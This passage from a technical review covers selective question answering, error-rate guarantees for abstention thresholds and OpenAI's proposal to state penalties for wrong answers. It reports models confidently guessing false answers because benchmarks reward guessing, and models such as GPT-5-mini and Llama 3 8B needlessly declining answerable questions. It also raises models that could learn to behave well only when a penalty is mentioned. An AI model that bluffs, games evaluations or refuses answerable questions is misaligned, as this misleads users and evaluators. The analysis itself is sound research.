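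Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, use a rule of this kind, in which a threshold counts only if every stricter one also passes. They justify it by noting that the error rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. The ten answers in the first section showed that this is only a tendency, and *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) treats it as only approximately true. Fixed-order testing does not depend on this tendency, but it does need a sensible starting point, because the strictest thresholds accept only a handful of answers and no bound on so few can be below 5%.

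Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of thresholds fixed in advance, using the Bonferroni correction. In their experiments, they drop the correction and justify this by fixed-order testing. But their published procedure tries every score in the held-out data as a threshold and keeps the loosest one that passes, even if a stricter one failed. Neither argument covers this procedure, so the experiments show how well the method works in practice, but the proven guarantee does not apply to them.

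Salem and colleagues chose among 100 thresholds using a 95% bound for each, and the lack of correction for this search may also explain their result. The measured error rate exceeded their 10% limit in 9% to 11% of trials, depending on the model, instead of at most 5%. They attribute this to having only about 586 held-out questions, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for small samples too. Chance in the test probably explains part of the excess, since a system with a true error rate of 9% will sometimes get more than 10% of a few hundred test answers wrong.

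### How many answers a certificate needs

If n answers contain no errors, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Certifying an error rate below 5% takes 59 flawless answers, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The bound never reaches zero, so no finite test can certify that a system makes no errors.

Only answers above the threshold count toward these totals, so a system with 20% coverage needs about 1,500 test questions to produce 300 answers. Someone has to establish the correct answer to each question.

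A single error among 300 answers raises the bound to about 1.6%, and certifying a 1% limit despite one error takes 473 answers. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without a mistake. A developer therefore needs either a system with an error rate well below 0.5% or a much larger test to certify 1%.

The number of test questions needed also depends on the type of bound. Wang and colleagues tested a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, as did Dong and Shinnou. It is easier to compute than the Clopper–Pearson bound but looser, and it needs 600 flawless answers to certify a 5% error limit, ten times as many as Clopper–Pearson.

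### Errors among all questions and errors among answers

A 5% limit on the error rate can mean that at most 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, or that at most 5% of the given answers are wrong. The share of all questions answered wrongly equals the error rate among answers multiplied by coverage, the share of questions the system answers. A system that answers 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong meets a 5% limit among all questions, yet 25% of its answers are wrong. A user who acts on the answers needs the limit to apply to the answers given.

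Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, limit errors among all questions. Their method comes from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out examples to give guarantees without assuming anything about how the model works. A decline counts as no error, so making the threshold stricter can only remove errors. That is why the method can search through thresholds without a correction. It chooses the loosest one at which

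(errors + 1)/(n + 1)

is at most the limit, where n is the number of held-out questions, including those the system declined. With 1,000 questions and a 5% limit, 49 errors are acceptable. In the invented example, the system would reach 49 errors at roughly 750 answers, if errors are spread evenly between the last two rows. It would then answer about 75% of questions instead of 40% or 50%, but about 6.5% of its answers would be wrong.

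The basic guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of held-out questions the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore also tested versions that hold with 95% confidence. With enough held-out questions, the best of these performed almost the same as the basic version.

One experiment applied the method to Google's Gemini Pro. The model answered each question once, then ten more times with more randomness, and then judged how many of the ten matched its original answer. The system gave the original answer only if enough matched. One test used 4,000 puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, given where others saw that person during the day. With 3,200 held-out puzzles and a 10% limit, the system declined 11.7% of new puzzles and answered 8.2% of all new puzzles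 wrongly. A version that used the probability the model had assigned to its own answer declined 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. Both met the limit. Among only the puzzles they answered, the error rates were about 9.3% and 10.8%, so the second version would have broken a 10% limit on errors among answers.

These figures depend on how answers are graded. For the puzzles, Gemini itself compared each answer with the correct one, and a manual check of 100 comparisons found four mistakes. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues conclude that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one. In open-ended tests, COIN and CIC count an answer as correct if a program rates its wording as similar enough to the reference answer, so an answer with the wrong year can pass. The guarantee therefore limits only the errors that the grader detects, and a user may find more.

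### What COIN and CIC achieved

COIN and CIC both limit the error rate among answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* describes LEC, a later method with the same aim. LEC requires the expected number of wrong answers to stay below a chosen percentage of the expected number of answers, which allows less cautious thresholds.

Wang and colleagues tested COIN on five language models, using multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. They split the questions in half at random 100 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. The average error rate stayed below every limit they tried. With a 15% error limit on CommonsenseQA, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers under COIN and 49% under an earlier method, conformal alignment.

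An odd result in the same experiments shows that averages can hide failures. With a 25% limit, another model, Vicuna-13B, kept an average of 92% of its correct answers under the looser Hoeffding bound but only 79% under the Clopper–Pearson bound. A looser bound can never accept more answers than a tighter one, so the difference must come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues recorded zero for any trial in which the measured error rate exceeded the limit. That must have happened in at least 13 of the 100 Clopper–Pearson trials to produce these averages, though some of those trials may have exceeded the limit because of chance in the test half.

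Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven openly available models from 2023 and 2024, again with 100 random splits. The table gives their TriviaQA results with the Clopper–Pearson bound for five of the models.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage with a 5% limit | Error rate among those answers | Splits with no valid threshold | Coverage with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
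| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 4.0% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 4.2% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 3.7% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 3.8% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 5.7% | 99 | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B makes more errors overall than Qwen2.5-14B, but it answers more questions under a 5% error limit because its scores better separate right answers from wrong ones. Lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduces the share of questions that every model answers by at least 20 percentage points.

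For Vicuna-7B, CIC found a threshold in only one of 100 splits, and 5.7% of the test answers were wrong with that threshold. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is a 95% probability that the method either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the limit. If the method rarely finds a threshold, those it does find can miss the limit far more than 5% of the time. On CommonsenseQA, CIC certified Vicuna-13B at 5% in 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. A developer who keeps drawing new test sets until one produces a certificate should not trust the result.

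### When new questions differ from the test questions

All of these methods assume that the held-out questions and future questions come from the same source, so that a future question could just as well have been in the test. This assumption is called exchangeability. Users break it by asking about new events, new products and subjects that the developer did not expect.

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another source, such as news stories or trivia. When the model assigned a probability of 60% to its answer, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on those from the other source. A confidence threshold that is safe for familiar questions therefore lets through too many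 wrong answers to unfamiliar ones.

Declining every unfamiliar question would discard many correct answers, since the model still got 40% to 48% of them right on four of the five other sources. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, small program to predict whether the model's answer was right. It used the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer, and they trained it on SQuAD questions plus questions from a third source. At 80% accuracy on answered questions, coverage rose from 48% to 56%, while a perfect ordering of the same model's answers would have allowed 75%. Training on one kind of unfamiliar question therefore helps only partly with another kind. These coverage figures also come from thresholds fitted to the test mix itself, and a developer who doesn't know what users will ask cannot set the threshold that way.

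More recent models have the same weakness, even when the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold to limit errors to 10% of the answers that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave to school science questions. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, the error rate among answers rose to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold for the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A prompt in formal academic language had little effect, with an error rate of 7.8%, so a developer cannot easily tell in advance which changes are harmless.

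*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar failure when several models work together. A developer sets the threshold while the model answers alone, but in use the model reads other models' answers before giving its own. Its confidence on the same question then reflects what the others said, so the threshold no longer guarantees the error limit. An attacker who controls one of the other models could exploit this.

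A mismatch can also make a system too cautious. Salem and colleagues took thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, and applied them to the science questions. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 29% of them, compared with about 70% when the threshold came from science questions. Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-4B answered none.

The remedy is to test again on enough questions of the new kind. With 25 science questions, even a flawless result gives an upper bound of 11.3% on the error rate, so Llama could not answer any questions under a 10% limit. With 50 test questions it could answer 28% of questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. A developer with no checked questions in a new field cannot certify an error limit there.

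Random mistakes in the answer key make the method more cautious, because most answers above the threshold are right and random flips mainly turn these into apparent errors. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the right-or-wrong labels in the held-out set, the error limit held in every trial, but coverage fell from 85% to 8.5%. A grader that systematically accepts a certain kind of wrong answer would make the method less cautious.

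### When the average hides a group

Suppose an assistant gives 90% of its answers in English and 10% in Portuguese, and that 2% of the English answers and 25% of the Portuguese answers are wrong. Its overall error rate is 4.3%, so it meets a 5% limit even though a quarter of its Portuguese answers are wrong. The overall rate also changes with the mix of languages. If the share of answers in Portuguese doubles, the rate rises to 6.6%, although the assistant is no worse in either language.

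Salem and colleagues tested this with easy, medium and hard science questions. They set a single threshold on an equal mix of the three, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of its breaches were small, but the guarantee allowed breaches in at most 5% of trials.

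The test used the model's own confidence to define "hard" questions, which complicates the result because a shift toward hard questions was by construction a shift toward low scores. When the test was repeated with a different model's scores defining difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

Group-wise calibration sets a separate threshold for each group, using held-out questions from that group. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, Qwen and Llama stayed within the error limit in every trial of the original test. Because Gemma's scores poorly predicted which answers were right, it still exceeded the limit in 11% of trials, compared with 15% under the single threshold.

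Separate thresholds do not guarantee that every group is safe at once, because each has its own 5% chance of failure. HG-CRC, the method Salem and colleagues propose, divides the 5% among the groups. If a question fails its own group's threshold, the system tries a threshold for a broader group. The developer sets this broader threshold using only the questions that no narrower threshold accepted. Those questions are harder than average, so the broader threshold has to be strict.

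When the mix of questions stayed the same, HG-CRC lowered coverage from 85% to 48% for Qwen, from 70% to 48% for Llama and from 29% to 8% for Gemma. For Qwen, the error rate among answers fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the 10% limit, which suggests that the method declines many questions unnecessarily. About ten points of Qwen's 37-point drop in coverage came from dividing the 5%, and the rest mainly from the stricter thresholds for leftover questions.

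Small groups are the hardest to protect. HG-CRC considers any group with at least 30 held-out questions, but with the 5% divided among five groups, certifying a 10% limit requires 44 flawless answers, so a group of 30 or 40 questions can never get its own threshold. A developer would need about 600 flawless answers per group to certify a 1% limit in each of 20 groups, or 12,000 in total, compared with 299 for a single overall limit. The developer must also know the groups in advance. If nobody separated questions about rare diseases from other medical questions, no certificate covers them.

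### Long answers with many claims

So far we have treated an answer as either right or wrong, but a biography or a medical explanation contains dozens of claims. If each of 30 claims has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole text will be error-free only 55% of the time. Declining to give the text because of one doubtful date would discard 29 claims that are probably right.

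Alternatively, a system can delete the doubtful claims or make them less specific. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) traces the second approach to a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which makes a claim less specific until it can meet a correctness guarantee.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) develops a method for long texts called "selective abstraction". The model writes its answer and splits it into single claims. It gives each claim a confidence score and, for any claim below a threshold, writes a series of vaguer versions. A claim that Amelia Earhart was born on July 24, 1897 might become "in July 1897", then "in 1897", then "in the 19th century". The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, or drops the claim if none is. The model then joins the remaining claims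 into a readable text.

Goren and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an error that Google's chatbot Bard made in a 2023 demonstration. Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken almost two decades earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value afterward. Saying that the telescope "has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been correct and still informative.

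Coverage needs a new definition here, because the system answers every question but gives less information. Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. If N people exist in a database and M of them fit the claim, its information is

1 − log M / log N.

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer version keeps about 70% of the information. Coverage is the total information in the revised text divided by the total in the original.

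The tests covered five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. A separate model checked each claim against Wikipedia. Making doubtful claims vaguer reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 21% for the biographies and 13% for the other questions, compared with deleting those claims. The largest reduction on biographies was 36%, for GPT-5.2. Compared with asking the model to rewrite each doubtful claim, the reduction was 7% to 8%. The checker counted claims as wrong when it found no support for them, so some of the errors may be true statements missing from Wikipedia.

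One example shows how much error can remain. Qwen3-30B explained the Ice Bucket Challenge, a 2014 charity campaign, and the checker found no support for 55% of its claims. With a threshold of 90 out of 100 on the model's confidence scale, that share fell to 35% and the text kept 67% of its information. With a threshold of 95, the share was still 26%, and the text lost about half of its information. The revision dropped the claim that the campaign had raised $115 million in eight weeks, but kept one that it "generated $2.8 million in the 2010s". Even if the remaining claim is literally true, it would give a reader a badly wrong idea of the campaign's size.

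The model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, so the threshold has to be set using held-out data. Goren and colleagues take each claim in a set of held-out answers and find the lowest threshold at which the version the system keeps is correct. They then choose an overall threshold high enough for all but the permitted share of claims. Over 100 repetitions for each model, the error rate was close to the target on average, with some variation. Each repetition used only 30% of the prompts, or about 55 biographies. These contain many more than 55 claims, but a model that confuses two people with the same name will get many claims wrong at once, so the claims provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

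The limit also applies to individual claims, not to whole answers. If 5% of claims are wrong, a text of 30 claims contains 1.5 errors on average. If errors were independent, about one such text in five would be entirely correct.

Human and AI judges generally preferred the vaguer texts to the originals, though the strength of the preference varied by model. But readers cannot tell from a vague sentence that the system was unsure of the details, so selective abstraction on its own is not an open refusal to answer. Goren and colleagues recommend that systems used for high-stakes questions disclose where they have removed detail.

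## OpenAI's proposal to state the penalty for a wrong answer

The thresholds in the last section filter the answers of a model that would otherwise guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the tests developers use to compare them give points for guesses. They propose that a test question should state how many points a wrong answer loses, so that the model can decide when to decline. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, works at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which *Nature* published in April 2026.

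"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. It gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was asked for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

### Why guessing never scores worse than declining

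Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, Chow's rule sets the threshold at zero, because a guess can earn a point at no risk. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random on 40 questions it can't answer gains about 10 points.

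In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, or standard tests, score a decline. Nine gave it no credit, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The exception was WildBench, which uses another language model to grade responses to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer can still score higher than an honest decline.

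The survey covered ten tests chosen for their influence, so it doesn't show how common this kind of grading is among all tests. Some measures subtract points for errors, including the AA-Omniscience leaderboard and a "net score" that Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration, but this does not fix the problem. A model that got every question wrong and stated 0% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would get only wrong answers.

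### Why a model trained only on true text still makes false statements

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is called a base model, and further training turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will generally make false statements even if all its training text is true.

The proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. A base model can act as a judge because it assigns a probability to every statement, so one can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a cut-off. In the judging test, half the statements come from the same source as the training text and are valid. The other half are false statements drawn at random from all the plausible ones. If there are E plausible false statements and V valid ones, the cut-off is 1/E and the theorem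 is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between how often the model's statements fall above the cut-off and how often statements from real text do.

The factor of 2 comes from both kinds of misjudgment. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the statement's 1/(2E) share of the judging test. If the model rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement a low probability. When δ is zero, the model writes low-probability statements as often as they occur in real text. The few valid ones can account for only a little of this output, so most of it must be false.

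A birthday example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error rate. Suppose that texts about one person's birthday give the right date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 10%. A base model has learned this pattern from texts about other people but has never seen this person's date. It outputs "I don't know" 10% of the time and spreads the remaining 90% evenly over 365 dates. Each date then has a probability of about 0.25%, just under the cut-off of 1/364. When used to judge answers, the model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up 45% of the judging test. There are two valid statements and δ is zero, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 45% − 2/364, or about 89.5%. The model's actual error rate is 89.8%.

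The example also shows why adding honest declines to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The base model declines as often as people do in the text, whether or not it has learned the answer.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate the minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern by counting those that appear exactly once in the training data. The method comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are about people who are mentioned only once, then about 20% of further mentions will be about people who are not in the data at all. The model may well have memorized those 200 birthdays, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

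This gives the paper's best-known example. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability at least 99%, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that appear once and N is the number of examples. With 364 wrong dates per person and δ at zero, a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7% for a million examples, but 18.9% for a billion.

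This floor on the error rate can't be much higher. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a base model that memorizes every fact it has seen. When asked about a fact it hasn't seen, the model declines as often as real text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With enough data, its error rate is almost exactly s.

Country capitals appear many times in training data, so the theorem sets no floor on the error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. But a low floor doesn't ensure a low error rate. Books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They also cite letter counting as a task that language models are poorly suited to, because the models process text in chunks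 rather than letters. DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found one.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though many writers have claimed that it is inevitable for all language models. As a counterexample, they describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions with known answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to everything else.

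The theorem allows this because of the term δ. Suppose further training makes the model in the birthday example say "I don't know" every time. All of its output then lies above the cut-off, while only 10% of real text does, so δ is 90%. The floor falls from 89.5% to below zero, so the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

Training a model to predict text keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. Training it to be an assistant has other goals and can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a form of calibration, but δ concerns how often the model writes certain statements, so an assistant with a large δ can still state its confidence accurately.

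So hallucination is avoidable in principle, but the argument doesn't address coverage. The calculator with a database avoids errors by declining when it has no answer, just as Rivest and Sloan's program does by always outputting "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text.

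To be useful, a model must also recognize which questions it would get wrong. This isn't necessarily easier for a more capable model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

### Two OpenAI models on the same questions

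SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2024. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare o4-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with its successor GPT-5-mini. They first asked the questions without a scoring rule, then asked them again and told the models to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered questions |
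|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, instructed to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, instructed to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.1 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score below zero, so a model that declined every question would beat them both. More than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong.

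The instruction to guess reverses the models' ranking on accuracy. With it, the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 6, so it had needlessly declined roughly one in eleven of the questions it declined. By that measure it chose well when to decline, but it was worse at recognizing when an answer it gave was wrong.

### How a stated penalty works

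Kalai and colleagues propose adding a short instruction to each question. For a threshold of 75%, it would tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The *Nature* version calls a question with such an instruction an "open rubric". When the scoring rule is not stated, the rubric is closed.

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them, with the penalty stated in the instructions to students. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty too. They would do this in the tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, because specialized tests for hallucination rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

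A test has to state its penalty for a wrong answer because no single value suits every use. A made-up meaning for an acronym usually does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model that declines at the right rate for a penalty of 1 will answer too rarely for a penalty of 0 and too often for a penalty of 9. If the test does, the same model can do well at all three penalties by changing how confident it must be before it answers.

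A penalty can also be expressed as partial credit for declining. With a penalty of 3, the equivalent rule gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Under either rule, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used the partial-credit wording in their main experiment because they considered it easier to understand.

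### Four models with and without a stated penalty

In February 2026 they ran the SimpleQA questions on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple consistency check to reduce errors. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and declines otherwise.

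The table shows the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with a penalty of 1, no rule stated | Accuracy, instructed to guess | Score with a penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
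| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When no rule was stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions each model got wrong, so coverage can be calculated. For Gemini, the check reduced coverage from about 99% to 70% and raised accuracy on answered questions from 72% to 87%. For GPT-5, coverage fell from about 93% to 56%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 53% to 75%. With the check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

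Claude's results show how ordinary accuracy penalizes caution. Without a rule, Claude declined about a third of the questions and scored 12 points below GPT-5. When both models were told to guess, the gap shrank to 4 points.

When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt such methods. The result for a penalty of zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because they used a different procedure there. Declining makes no sense when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. A developer could also use that procedure to raise accuracy on an ordinary test.

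Stating the penalty had a modest effect compared with the check. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised the unaided models' scores by 3 (Gemini) to 20 points (Grok). But for three of the four models, the check alone did at least as well as stating the penalty alone. Adding the stated penalty to the check raised scores by only 2 to 5 points.

The experiment also tested penalties of 3 and 9, which made answering worthwhile only above 75% and 90% confidence, respectively. In all but one case, the models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At both penalties, all four unaided models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. These negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the given answers were correct with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9. Stating a threshold in the prompt therefore does not guarantee that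 a model's answers will meet it.

### I-CALM: payoffs in an ordinary prompt

Anyone who writes instructions for a model can use the same idea outside tests. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, gives payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 70% confident.

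They tested I-CALM on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many about little-known subjects. Whenever a model declined, they asked for its best guess anyway to see whether declining had been needless. The table compares I-CALM with a plain question, a prompt that merely allows the model to say "I don't know", and a threshold on the model's stated confidence, set to give the same coverage as I-CALM. Each cell gives coverage, then accuracy on answered questions.

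| Model | Plain question | Permission to decline | Confidence threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97%, 46.7% | 29%, 78.0% | 56%, 67.7% | 56%, 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9%, 55.6% | 70%, 67.5% | 71%, 67.0% | 71%, 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96%, 31.7% | 0.2%, 87.9% | 45%, 42.9% | 45%, 48.5% |

I-CALM made all three models more accurate when they answered, and GPT-5 mini still gave 81% of the answers it would have got right. Only giving the models permission to decline worked about as well as I-CALM for Gemini, but it made Llama, a small model from 2024, decline almost everything. None of the models reached the 70% accuracy that the payoffs required.

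The paper's headline result is that I-CALM improves the quality of declines by 28.7% compared with the confidence threshold. Zong and colleagues measure quality as the share of would-be errors that the model declines minus the share of would-be correct answers that it declines. The 28.7% is the average of a 78% improvement for Llama, a 16% improvement for Gemini and an 8% deterioration for GPT-5 mini. The average therefore depends heavily on Llama, the oldest and smallest of the three models.

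Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini with each part of the prompt removed in turn. Without the payoffs, coverage rose from 56% to 76% and accuracy on answered questions fell from 64% to 57%. Without the principles, coverage was 68% and accuracy 58%. Without the request for a confidence score, the model became far too cautious, answering only 25% of the questions, though its accuracy on those rose to 74%.

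Another of their tests is less encouraging for stating penalties. When they raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%. These figures match the version of the prompt without the principles. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 lowered the share of wrong answers to 28.5%. The model still answered some questions, although it should have answered none when declining earned 40 and a correct answer earned 1.

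Kalai and colleagues treat penalties and partial credit as interchangeable, and their small test suggested that models perform similarly with either. The results for GPT-5 mini suggest that the wording can matter a lot. A developer who wants a limit on errors would still need held-out questions. Zong and colleagues show how to set a certified threshold on the confidence scores that I-CALM produces.

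### Objections and replies

People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how much harm a wrong answer would do them. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect, but reply that models are currently always in "exam mode", and that a stated rule lets models distinguish an exam where guessing is expected from a situation where it isn't. They add that a test could instead leave the rule unstated and score each answer by the harm it would do. This would show whether a model can judge the stakes for itself, but it is difficult to agree on how much harm each answer would do.

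This reply leaves a gap, because a model could learn to decline only when a prompt mentions a penalty, and it would still score very well under open rubrics while guessing everywhere else. Instructions can change a model's behavior greatly. GPT-5-mini's rate of declining fell from 63% to 1.5% when the prompt told it to guess. Evaluators would therefore need to use open rubrics alongside tests that don't mention a penalty. The gap matters less for companies that build their own assistants, because they can state a penalty in the hidden instructions that accompany every user's question. OpenAI's own rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't assign numbers to them.

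It is also unclear how much test scoring contributes to hallucination. The experiment shows that a useful method would lower a model's accuracy score, but not that developers have rejected such methods for that reason. Nobody in the study trained a model using open rubrics. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower on SimpleQA accuracy than the model before it. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that hallucination has decreased substantially since the early models, during years when accuracy was the usual measure.

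Better search and reasoning let models answer more questions without guessing, and OpenAI notes that some models already come close to 100% on SimpleQA. But some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of a person who has never made it public. When a search finds nothing, a model still scores better on average by guessing than by declining if the test scores only accuracy.

Another objection is that correct, wrong and declined are too few categories. A model can say that Kalai's birthday is "sometime in autumn", which is true but incomplete. It can also say that it is only fairly sure, or ask what the user means. A question about phones might concern cell phones or landlines, and nobody can grade the answer without knowing which the user meant. Long answers raise the difficulty described in the last section, because the theory counts a whole biography as an error if it contains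 one false claim.

Kalai and colleagues agree that the three categories are a simplification, but defend them as an improvement on two. They add that precise statements of confidence can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The defense is reasonable for short factual questions, where a grader can usually tell an answer from a decline. For hedged answers, the scoring rule would have to specify how much credit to give "sometime in autumn", and a model given the rule could learn to be vague whenever a vague answer would score higher than declining.

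## Training a model to decline, compared with filtering its answers

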